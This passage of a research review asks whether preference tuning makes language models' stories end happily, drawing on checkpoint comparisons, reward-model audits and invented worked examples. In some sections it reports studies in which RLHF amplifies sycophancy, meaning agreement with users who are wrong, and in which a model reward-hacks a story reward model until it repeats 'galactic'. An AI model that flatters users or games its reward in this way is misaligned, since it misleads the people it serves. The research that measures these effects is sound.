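In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. From the model's internal activity on these stories, they derived an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity that accompanies text about that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

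They then compared the base model with the finished one just before each replied to a user. Post-training had strengthened the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad". It had weakened those for "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic", but also those for "spiteful" and "obstinate". Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a shift towards lower valence and lower arousal. For example, when a user called the model "basically perfect", the base model's reply was flattered and modest, while the finished model's reply described the praise as uncomfortable. The shift was much the same for neutral and distressing questions.

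The pattern resembles Olmo's fiction, in which anger became rare while sadness rose slightly above the human level. But the measurement concerns the tone of an assistant about to answer, and an assistant with a subdued tone can still write a story with a happy ending. It therefore doesn't show that Claude's stories became gloomier after post-training, which would be the opposite of a positivity bias. The comparison also treats post-training as a single step, so it can't show what preference tuning contributed.

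Evidence from other models is firmer for valence than for arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first part of the work on two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main dimension along which the emotion vectors differed matched human ratings of valence about as well as in Claude, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, compared with Claude's 0.81. For arousal, the best correlation was 0.45, compared with 0.66 in Claude, and it was at most 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories used to find the vectors. The paper did not compare base models with tuned ones.

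Post-training also does not always make a model's replies calmer. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models unsolvable puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. The base versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo expressed similar amounts of frustration. Post-training reduced it in Qwen and Olmo but increased it in Gemma. The researchers then applied DPO to Gemma with just 280 pairs of answers, in which a calm answer was preferred to a frustrated answer to the same question. The share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%.

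That experiment showed that preference tuning can make a model calmer, just as Ziegler and colleagues showed that it can make one more cheerful. Tuning can push emotion in whichever direction the preference pairs favour, so the method does not inherently produce flatness or happiness. The results for Gemma also give reason not to use conversations as evidence about fiction. Soligo and colleagues found that post-training made the 27-billion-parameter version more emotional in conversation, while Li and colleagues found that the tuned 12-billion-parameter version wrote less emotional fiction than its base model did.

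### Calm sentences and happy endings

None of these studies recorded how a story turned out. Li and colleagues came closest when they cut stories at the 90% mark and had models write the rest. In that last part, 39.5% of the human authors' sentences showed conflict, surprise or curiosity, compared with 19.5% of the final Olmo model's. Neutral sentences made up 27.9% of the human endings and 45.4% of the model's. They do not report warmth and sadness separately for this part, so the emotional balance of the endings is also unknown.

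Even that balance would not show how the characters fared. If a model replaced angry scenes with neutral ones, the characters might have made up, or they might have stopped speaking to each other. Readers would have to judge the outcomes of the continuations to tell which.

Lost tension has the same ambiguity, because a predictable ending can be happy or sad. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured tension by whether a model could predict a story's ending from what came before. Stories by leading models had the lowest tension of any collection they tested, even though judge models with scoring guides rated them above professional human fiction.

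Tian and colleagues collected human judgements of protagonists' fortunes that are difficult to explain by lost intensity alone. A model that only muted its stories should write fewer steady falls and fewer steady rises, since both leave the protagonist's fortunes far from where they started. GPT-4 wrote far fewer steady falls than people did, but it wrote steady rises about three times as often, so something also made the outcomes better, at least for that model.

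## Which comparisons can isolate the effect of preference tuning

The difference between a tuned model's stories and human stories is the sum of four smaller differences, only one of which comes from preference tuning.

### Dividing the gap into four parts

Let each name below stand for a rate of happy endings. "Tuned" is the model after preference tuning, "SFT" and "base" are earlier checkpoints of the same model, "corpus" is the fiction in its training text, and "reference" is the set of human stories chosen for comparison. Then:

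tuned − reference = (tuned − SFT) + (SFT − base) + (base − corpus) + (corpus − reference)

The table works this through with invented rates.

| Stories | Happy endings | Lead over the next row | Source of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model after preference tuning | 78% | 6 points | preference tuning |
| Model after SFT | 72% | 12 points | example answers |
| Base model | 60% | 2 points | imperfect learning, or sampling |
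| Fiction in the training corpus | 58% | 8 points | choice of reference stories |
| Reference stories | 50% | – | – |

Preference tuning accounts for 6 points of the 28-point total gap. A researcher who compared the finished model with people would measure all 28 points, and one who compared it with its base model would measure 18, three times the effect of preference tuning. Only a comparison with the SFT checkpoint isolates the 6 points. If the developers added RLVR afterwards, the finished model's score would need a fifth term to account for it.

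Reporting the effect of preference tuning in points is safer than reporting it as a share of the gap, because the share also depends on the reference stories. If 70% of the reference stories had ended happily, the gap would have been 8 points, and preference tuning would have accounted for three quarters of it, even with the same model.

Even the 6-point increase depends on the rate before preference tuning. Going from 72% to 78% multiplies the odds of a happy ending by 1.38. The same factor would have raised the base model's rate from 60% to 67%, but it would have added only about one point for a model that already ended 95% of its stories happily. If preference tuning has a small effect after SFT, the reason may therefore be that SFT had already brought the rate close to 100%.

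### Book reviews at several stages of training

In the closest published work to this decomposition, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared human book reviews with reviews by a base model and by two models built on it. They took ten reader reviews for each of 742 books from Goodreads and had every model write ten reviews of each book. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative, and they averaged the marks for each book.

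| Reviewer | Training | Books averaging above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads users | – | 2.8% |
| Llama-2 | pretraining only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna | SFT | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | SFT and RLHF | 82.1% |

The design has two strengths. The models probably learned partly from the human reviews, since Goodreads pages appear in a web archive that Meta used to train the first Llama. The base model was also only slightly more positive than the readers, which suggests that pretraining added little positivity.

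Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces diversity the most. Their figures support this less firmly than they appear to, because different developers trained Vicuna and Llama-2-chat, starting from the same base model but each using their own example answers. The 37-point difference between the models therefore combines the effect of RLHF with that of any difference between the two sets of examples. Separating these effects would require comparing Llama-2-chat with its own SFT checkpoint.

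The measure also exaggerates the last step, from Vicuna to Llama-2-chat, because a book with ten reviews averages above 0.95 only if all ten are positive. If every review from a given source had the same chance of being positive, that chance would have to be about 70% for the human readers, 75% for the base model, 92% for Vicuna and 98% for Llama-2-chat to match the table. The chance would then rise 17 points between the base model and Vicuna, but only 6 between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat. The odds would rise by a factor of about four at each step. These figures are rough because real books differ in how well people like them, but they show that the ranking of SFT and RLHF can depend on the scale.

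Sampling settings do not explain the result. Llama-2-chat's reviews remained far more positive than the readers' at every temperature from 0.5 to 1.5. At 1.5, with no limit on unlikely tokens, only about half of its reviews were coherent enough to keep. Asking the model to write as one of ten celebrities reduced the positivity more, cutting the share of uniformly praised books from 82.1% to 58.1%.

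For the 2025 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned both the base model and Llama-2-chat on 360 human reviews of 72 recent books. The base model became somewhat more positive but stayed close to the human reviews. Llama-2-chat became less positive, though much of its excess positivity remained. The fine-tuning therefore did not undo the earlier tuning, although three passes over 360 reviews is little training.

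Reviews are a poor substitute for stories because a review's sentiment is its verdict on the work, and a review can praise a tragic story such as *Anna Karenina*. An assistant may also have learned to be polite about other people's work, which has no obvious bearing on how it writes about invented characters. The results make it plausible that post-training raises positivity well above the level of the source text, but they don't show how large the effect is in fiction.

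### Raw text and chat instructions

For fiction, the best stage-by-stage evidence still comes from Li and colleagues, who compared four Olmo checkpoints, each trained from the one before. But their comparison of the base model with the SFT checkpoint gave the two models different inputs, a problem most such comparisons share.

The base model received only the opening of the story. The tuned models received the same opening with instructions to act as a fiction writer, keep the author's style and continue the story "to its conclusion" in about as many words as the author had used. If the tuned models resolve their plots more often, they may just be following these instructions.

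Li and colleagues measured part of this effect with a control. They put the same instruction, as ordinary text, in front of the story opening and ran the base model again. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*.

| Measure | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict, surprise and curiosity | 79.0% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
| Neutral sentences | 13.3% | 18.8% | 35.0% |
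| Variety of style between stories (human = 1) | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 |

For *The New Yorker*, the instruction alone produced about a quarter of the change in emotion between the base model and SFT, and more than nine tenths of the change in variety of style. It also made topic jumps more uneven, while training had the opposite effect. In the other two collections, the instruction barely changed the base model's emotional range or style. Li and colleagues therefore treat the difference between base and SFT as the combined effect of training and interface, and they urge caution about the style result for *The New Yorker*.

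The control is incomplete because a base model may treat an instruction as part of the document and continue it in some other way, so the same words can affect it less than they affect a tuned model. A second control would give the tuned models the bare opening without any instruction. If they still wrote their usual kind of story, the habit would come from the model rather than the instruction. The original control also did not record how the stories ended, which is the result that the words "to its conclusion" are most likely to affect.

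The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, because both checkpoints received the same instruction in the same format.

### Long sentences and missing endings

The length of the base model's sentences is a second reason to doubt it. Its *New Yorker* continuations averaged 498 words but only 12 sentences, or about 41 words per sentence. The human text averaged 875 words in 56 sentences, or about 16 words per sentence. The next table gives the average words per sentence, calculated from the lengths Li and colleagues report.

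| Collection | Human | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 16 | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| Tell Me A Story | 12 | 29 | 14 | 13 |
| StoryStar | 12 | 23 | 15 | 15 |

Some of the base model's text may have been degraded. This is an inference from the averages, not something Li and colleagues report. They sampled every model at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. They excluded the least likely tokens at each step, but one odd choice can still lead to another until the text stops making sense. The program that split the text into sentences looked for closing punctuation followed by a capital letter or an opening quotation mark or bracket, so it would have counted text that had lost its punctuation as one very long sentence. Alternatively, the base model might have written long, coherent sentences. Reading a sample would show which explanation is right.

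Sentence length matters because the emotion classifier gives each sentence a single label. A 41-word sentence is more likely than a 16-word one to contain a quarrel or a surprise, and less likely to be labeled neutral. The base model showed more conflict, surprise and curiosity than the human authors, and the gap was largest in *The New Yorker*, where the model's sentences were longest, and smallest in StoryStar, where they were shortest. Three collections are too few to establish a pattern, but shorter sentences could explain part of the apparent drop in emotion after pretraining.

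The same doubt applies to the cleaner comparison between SFT and DPO. In *The New Yorker*, sentences were about a third shorter after DPO than after SFT, and neutral narration rose by eight points. In Tell Me A Story, sentence length hardly changed and neutral narration rose by only 2.4 points. Li and colleagues checked that their results held after allowing for the number of sentences in each continuation, but that check doesn't correct for the number of words per sentence, as scoring passages of equal length would.

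Judging a story's outcome instead of its sentences would avoid this difficulty, but it requires the story to have an ending. A base model may reach the length limit in the middle of a scene if the prompt doesn't ask it to finish the story.

Suppose that the base model in the invented example finishes only 40 of 100 stories and that 24 of those end happily. The rate of happy endings is 60% if a researcher drops the unfinished stories, but 24% if the researcher counts them as failures, which makes SFT seem to add 48 points instead of 12. Dropping them is better, but it assumes that they would have ended happily as often as the finished ones, and stories that wrap up quickly may be simpler and happier than the rest. Without that assumption, the true rate could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the unfinished stories would have ended happily, to 84%, if all of them would have.

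Tuned models can reach the token limit before finishing a story too. Li and colleagues capped every continuation at 2,048 tokens, or about 1,575 words at the 1.3 tokens per word they used to set the limits. Half of their *New Yorker* stories were at least 2,695 words long, so cutting one at the 40% mark left more than 1,600 words to write. A model that wrote the requested length would have stopped just short of the end. The tuned models usually wrote somewhat less than requested, which probably let many of them reach an ending, and later cuts leave fewer words to write. A study of outcomes that used these continuations would do best to start with those from stories cut at 80% and 90%.

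Using the same temperature for every model may not give a fair comparison. Post-training often concentrates a model's probabilities on fewer tokens, so at a temperature of 1.2 a tuned model may stay fluent while its base model starts to lose coherence. Lowering the temperature for only the base model would introduce a different bias, because low temperatures can favour the most common ending. The only way around this is to test several temperatures and report how many stories were coherent and complete at each.

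### Instruction tuning or RLHF

Several studies published in 2026 examine which stage of training changes a model's language. Their answers differ in large part because "instruction tuning" sometimes means SFT alone and sometimes means everything that separates a base model from the version the public uses.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 stylistic features, including em dashes, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", in text by 13 models. For each feature, Mahapatra divided the model's rate by the rate in human text, then averaged these ratios. Four base models had tuned counterparts, and the paper classifies two of those counterparts, both from the Llama family, as trained with RLHF. None of the four pairs differed significantly, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not cause the machine-like style.

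The lack of significance only weakly supports that conclusion, because the changes were large. The average ratio rose from 8 to 105 in the Olmo pair and more than doubled in two others. It fell only in the larger Llama pair, by 14%. These averages are also extremely unstable. The tuned Olmo model used headings about 2,097 times as often as the human text, and that one ratio contributes 87 of the 105 in an average over 24 features. A test on such data could easily miss a real effect. The Mistral comparison is also flawed because it pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the tuned one.

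*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) studied one of the same pairs, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the opposite conclusion. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words of essays, and the tuned model used none in 9,241. OpenAI's tuned model used 14 per thousand words. The paper infers from this that Meta's RLHF suppressed the dash while OpenAI's amplified it, and that RLHF is "the variable that determines the outcome".

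That pair of models supports neither conclusion, because the tuned Llama had been through both SFT and preference tuning. Like the 18 points in the invented example, the measured difference combines the effects of both stages, and no statistical test can separate them without a checkpoint from between the stages. For OpenAI's model, there was no base version to compare. Both studies also used essay topics, so they provide little evidence about fiction.

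*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) deals better with the missing checkpoint. It tested whether models can make random choices in stated proportions, and measured the error as total variation distance. With two options, this is the difference between the requested and actual share of either one, so a model that picks one option 80% of the time when asked for an even split has an error of 0.30. The tuned versions had larger errors than their base models in all three families, by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen.

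The Mistral result is the most informative because the model's developers describe it as having had SFT without RLHF. If that description is right, the effect does not require preference tuning. The study also included a control model that was trained further on text other than instructions. Its error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the tuned version. The increase in error therefore came from something about the instruction data, not from further training as such.

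This is relevant to happy endings because a model might state that half of all stories end badly and still be unable to write bad endings at that rate. The comparison cannot show what preference tuning adds in models that were also trained on example answers. The Llama model, which had RLHF, had a smaller gap than the Mistral model, which did not, but the two also differ in their pretraining and example answers.

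*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows separate lines of Olmo 3 models through the stages of post-training. It reports that the reasoning version lost most of its variety at SFT, while the conversational version lost most at DPO. DPO removed less variety from the reasoning version because SFT had left little to remove, and DPO restored some on three mathematics and coding tasks. A third version, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, typically kept 94% of the base model's variety.

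These differences arose within one family of models, so the effect of DPO varies even within a family. The paper also reports that SFT for the conversational version started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint. Li and colleagues used a conversational model. If its SFT started the same way, their comparison of the base and SFT models covers two rounds of supervised training, the first aimed at reasoning. This would not affect their comparison of the SFT and DPO models.

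Another approach is to trace a habit through the training data. Hamilton and Mimno searched the stories used to tune Olmo 3 for 11 words typical of machine-written stories, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse". At least one of these words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the stories in the preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The SFT data had a smaller share of such stories than the preference data, but almost four times as many of them (2,092 compared with 548).

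Neither count shows where the model acquired its habit of writing about lighthouses. For the preference data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers, while DPO trains on the contrast between preferred and rejected ones. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, DPO would have done little directly to make the model favour them. Generating a few thousand stories from each checkpoint would show when lighthouses become common, and happy endings could be counted in the same stories.

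### A sound test

A test of preference tuning needs two checkpoints of the same model, one saved just before that stage and one just after. Adding the base model and a sample of complete stories from its training corpus would provide the other terms of the decomposition. Several model families would be better than one, because developers build their preference data in different ways.

The result would be much easier to interpret if the researchers also trained a copy of the SFT checkpoint to imitate only the preferred answers from the preference data. If that copy wrote as many happy endings as the preference-tuned model, the cause would be the content of those answers and not the comparison with worse ones. This check matters for models like Olmo 3, whose preferred answers often came from a larger model with its own tendencies.

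All the models would continue the same story openings, both with and without the same written instruction. The openings should come from many genres and include some that point towards a bad end. The instruction, which the base model would also receive, would ask for a complete story of a given length without hinting at its mood. The token limit should be high enough for slow stories to finish. Readers would first record whether each story had ended. The researchers could then report each model's share of finished stories, along with the best and worst cases for the unfinished ones.

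Temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 would cover the usual range, and the result at 1.0 should count most. If the gap between the two checkpoints appeared only at 0.7, the low temperature would be amplifying a difference too small to see at the other two.

The people rating the outcomes should not know which model wrote a story or what the study is about. The researchers would mix the models' stories with the human originals and remove headings, closing remarks to the user and other signs that an assistant wrote the story.

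Stories written from the same opening are correlated. An opening set in a hospice will produce sad stories from any model, and preference tuning may change the endings of stories from some openings much more than others. The sound method is therefore to calculate the difference between the two checkpoints for each opening and treat the openings, not the stories, as the independent observations.

Suppose each checkpoint writes 2,000 stories, the true difference between checkpoints is 6 points, and that difference varies between openings with a standard deviation of 15 points. An analysis that treated every story as independent would report a margin of error of about 2.7 points, regardless of how many openings the stories came from. With 20 openings, the real margin would be about 7 points, too wide to tell the effect from zero. With 400 openings and five stories from each, it would be about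 3 points.

Most of the work is reading the stories. A single reader would need about 213 hours to read 2,000 stories of 800 words from each of two checkpoints, sampled at one temperature. Generating stories with a 32-billion-parameter model requires modest computing by comparison, since Li and colleagues generated about 280,000 continuations from the four Olmo checkpoints on four graphics processors.

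## Whether preference data and reward models favour positive stories

Comparing checkpoints can show that preference tuning made endings happier, but not why. One explanation is that judges slightly prefer happier stories and the reward model learns to score those stories higher. The mathematics of how training would amplify this preference is known, but it is much less certain that judges and reward models favour happier stories in the first place.

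### From a small lean to a large shift

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out how preference tuning changes the frequency of a behaviour. They wanted to explain sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but their central theorem holds for any behaviour that can be described by a number, including ending a story happily.

They start from the familiar formula for the ideal endpoint of training, written out in full, with r for a story's reward:

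new probability of a story = base probability × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's stories, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The base model is the model just before preference tuning, usually the SFT checkpoint. β here is the inverse of the drift penalty that Rafailov and colleagues call β, so a penalty of 0.1 becomes a β of 10. A larger β means stronger training pressure.

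Now let g be 1 for a story that ends happily and 0 for any other. The theorem gives the change in the share of happy endings as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together across the base model's stories:

new share − base share = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

For a yes-or-no trait like this one, the formula becomes easier to use. If p is the base share of happy endings, H is the average of e^(βr) among happy stories and U is the same average among unhappy ones, then:

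new share − base share = p × (1 − p) × (H − U) / Z

Suppose the base model ends 60% of its stories happily, and rewards for happy stories have the same spread as rewards for unhappy ones but are 0.5 higher. A judge with this preference would pick the happier of two otherwise equal stories about 62% of the time. With β at 2, H is e^1, or 2.72, times U. If U is 1, Z is 0.6 × 2.72 + 0.4, or 2.03, and the share of happy endings rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 1.72 / 2.03, or 20 percentage points, to 80%. With β at 4 and the same preference, the share rises to 92%.

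The factor p × (1 − p) is largest when the base model writes both kinds of ending equally often, and it is zero when the prompt fixes the ending. If a prompt asks for a story in which a ship sinks with everyone aboard, and the model always complies, training can only favour some sad stories over others. The table shows how the same 0.5 gap affects prompts with different base shares.

| Happy endings before tuning | After, β = 2 | After, β = 4 |
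|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

An experiment that used only openings with an obvious outcome could therefore miss a strong bias. Openings that could lead to either a good or a bad outcome would show it best.

These figures assume that the two groups of rewards have the same spread. Suppose instead that every happy story scores 0.5, while nine in ten unhappy stories score 0 and the tenth, a superb tragedy, scores 2. Happy stories still score higher on average, by 0.5 to 0.2. With β at 0.5, their share rises from 60% to 62%. With β at 2, it falls to 39%, because the formula gives each superb tragedy a weight of 55 and each happy story a weight of 2.7. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap in average reward reliably predicts the direction of change only when training pressure is weak.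 Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring stories of each kind matter most.

The same selection can happen without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N stories and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. If stories with happy endings always outscored those with unhappy ones, and 60% of stories ended happily, the best of four would end unhappily only when all four did, which is less than 3% of the time. Real reward models respond to much besides the ending, so the effect would be smaller, but best-of-N can show with little computation whether a reward model favours happy or unhappy endings.

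Shapira and colleagues applied it to sycophancy. They used many factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As N grew, keeping the highest-scoring of N replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. The gap in average scores had predicted the direction of the change in both groups, which is good reason to trust the theory even outside its idealised assumptions of unlimited data and perfect training.

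### Correcting the reward

The theory also offers a remedy. If H is larger than U, the developer subtracts a fixed amount λ from the reward of every happy story:

λ = (1/β) × ln(H / U)

If H is no larger than U, λ is zero. In the example with equal spreads, λ is 0.5 whatever the value of β, which cancels the bonus and leaves the share of happy endings at 60%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that don't exceed the base share, the corrected one is closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced. So it should keep as much as possible of the other qualities that the judges rewarded, such as better prose.

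The correction holds the share of happy endings at its level before preference tuning. If imitation of cheerful example answers had already raised the share to 78%, it would stay at 78%. The method also requires a program that recognises happy endings during training. If the program mistook warm prose for a happy ending, it would penalise warm prose, and the model could learn to avoid the penalty by writing happy endings in cold prose.

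Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computing, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts. This penalty keeps the average share from rising but allows some prompts to yield happier stories and others sadder ones. The researchers didn't train a model with either version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

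### Sentiment in general preference data

All of this assumes a reward gap exists. The easiest place to look for one is the preference datasets that developers already use, most of which contain everyday questions and answers.

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, found that simulated people in chatrooms were more cheerful than real ones, then looked for a cause in preference data. They compared the sentiment of preferred and rejected answers in PRISM, which was rated by people, and UltraFeedback, which was rated by an AI model. Preferred answers were more positive in both, and the difference was larger in PRISM, which suggests that AI judges are not the only source of the preference for positive answers.

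The finding is weak evidence about fiction for three reasons. PRISM alone supplied more than 136,000 answers, and in samples that large even a trivial difference is statistically significant. A helpful answer also tends to sound more positive than an apology or a refusal, so judges may have chosen positive answers because they were helpful. Finally, the researchers describe the link between the data and the models' behaviour as correlational.

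*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a study of what distinguishes preferred answers, found "only a very slight upward trend" towards choosing the more positive answer. Both chosen and rejected answers cluster at the very positive and very negative ends of the sentiment scale. The answers averaged about 950 characters, which is too short for most stories.

However, even a slight preference for positive answers may be enough to cause positivity bias. Choosing the more positive answer 53 times in 100 can cause a large shift under strong training pressure, but would barely show in charts of the chosen and rejected answers. Neither study can rule out a preference that small in stories, because neither looked at stories separately.

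### What reward models score highly

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models directly. It had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 possible replies, and each one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

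One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "felicity". Its lowest-scoring words included "murderers", "massacres" and "pathologist", which are hard to avoid in crime fiction. When the researchers compared the scores with two published lists of positive and negative words, positive words scored higher. In eight of the ten models, scores also varied more with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones.

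Positive words are the right answer to that question. To test whether the models favoured positive words regardless of the question, Christian and colleagues asked for "the worst thing ever" instead, and negative words then scored higher. The models had therefore learned to reward replies that fit the question. Such a model might score a bleak ending highly when the prompt calls for one, but the audit included no question as neutral as a request for a story.

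The reversal was not perfectly symmetrical, because for the negative question only five of the ten models were more sensitive to differences among negative words. Christian and colleagues suggest that the usual practice of asking raters which answer is better, never which is worse, may make reward models more sensitive to differences among positive words. If that holds for whole stories, a reward model might distinguish finely between degrees of happiness but score most sad endings alike. That would make it hard for an excellent tragedy to get the exceptional score it needs under strong training pressure.

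The audit also found that most of the models gave higher scores to more frequent English words. In many cases this remained true after controlling for the fact that positive words are more frequent. Nobody has checked whether the same applies to plots. If it does, reward models would favour whichever endings are most common in the text they learned from, and tuning would make those endings even more common, whether or not they are happy.

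### Values inherited from pretraining

The preference for common words points to a broader problem with attributing a reward model's scores to its judges. Developers make a reward model by training an existing language model further on comparisons, so it starts with whatever that model learned from its original text.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma, using a published list of words in two groups that psychologists call agency (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The word probabilities of the Llama and Gemma models showed the same split before any post-training.

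The researchers then trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the starting model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 or more, it largely closed, but a reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others. A pair of public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a clear gap, though their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves part of the starting model.

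Agency and communion are not measures of valence, since "success" is as positive as "love". The result still makes it harder to divide the excess of happy endings between pretraining and preference tuning. A reward model might favour endings where families reunite because its starting model learned from stories that end that way. Preference tuning would then raise the share of happy endings even if the judges had no preference for them, and a comparison of checkpoints would correctly place the increase at that stage.

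Training several reward models from different starting models on the same story comparisons would show whether a preference for happy endings comes from the comparisons or from the starting model. A preference of the same size in every reward model would suggest the comparisons, while one that varied with the starting model would suggest inheritance. DPO has the same problem even though it uses no separate reward model, because the model it trains also starts with existing tendencies.

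### Reward models for stories

Few reward models are trained mainly on fiction, and general-purpose ones judge it poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested seven reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, accurate and similar in length, so they differed only in literary merit. Standard reward models, which give each text a single score, agreed with human readers 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

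In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Four language models did most of the initial ranking, and people checked the results or took over where the models disagreed. Of eight existing reward models, the best picked the preferred story 49.7% of the time and four did worse than guessing. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached 66.3%.

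One of the reward models picked the preferred story only 14.9% of the time, well below chance, so it must have been rewarding something that the preferred stories had less of. Machine authorship partly explains this. Some prompts paired a preferred story by a person with rejected stories by language models, and existing reward models did significantly worse on these.

If machine-written stories end happily more often than human ones, such a reward model could make endings happier without scoring happiness, because the covariance in the theorem doesn't depend on why happy stories get higher rewards. In ordinary tuning, all the candidates have the same author, the model being trained. But some will resemble typical machine fiction more than others, and if those are also the happier ones, the share of happy endings will rise.

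Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs, and the better of two versions reached 75.0%. They did not measure how any of the stories ended. The training data would be a good place to start measuring, because in about 30,000 of the pairs a language model had rewritten a human story to make it worse, sometimes with instructions to change only the ending. If the rewritten endings tended to be happier than the originals, StoryReward may have learned to score happy endings lower.

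*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of human choices between stories. It contains 43,827 training pairs from Reddit and uses upvotes to measure which story readers preferred. Reward models trained on these pairs matched readers' choices on 78% of unseen pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models can therefore learn patterns in readers' choices, at least on Reddit.

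Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model hard against those patterns. They gave an already post-trained version of Qwen3.5 200 steps of training on LitBench's prompts, with a LitBench reward model as the only source of reward. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate creative writing test peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

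In a second run, another language model periodically read 32 of the stories, looked for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage and wrote a penalty for each. Three of the 16 entries on its list describe ways of making things turn out well:

- After the climax, the story adds several paragraphs of sentimental reflection.
- A villain or sceptic comes round to the protagonist's view within a single scene, often in tears.
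- A protagonist who feels guilty about a harmful act learns that it secretly saved many lives.

This is the closest to direct evidence that a reward model trained on readers' choices favours happy resolutions, but it is suggestive at best. The language model was looking for faults, and nobody counted how many stories ended happily before and after training. Another entry on the list describes circular dialogue about death and penance, which are not cheerful subjects. Sentimental epilogues also lengthen a story, and three other entries concern excessive length, so the epilogues could be a side effect of rewarding length.

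### The lighthouse keeper in the training data

"Galactic" became dominant in an experiment that pushed training unusually far, but finished commercial models have repetitive habits too. Hamilton and Mimno tried to trace one of these habits to its source. They gave each of five short requests, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times to each of four models: a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words.

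The words are three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor) and one place, the lighthouse, which appears in 51.2% of the stories. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Stories about gentle old trades in small communities resemble the cosy fiction that critics of machine writing complain about, so their origin might help explain why models write happy endings.

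The next table shows how often six of the words appear per million words in the models' stories, in contemporary novels and in the fiction from two stages of Olmo 3's training.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
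| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

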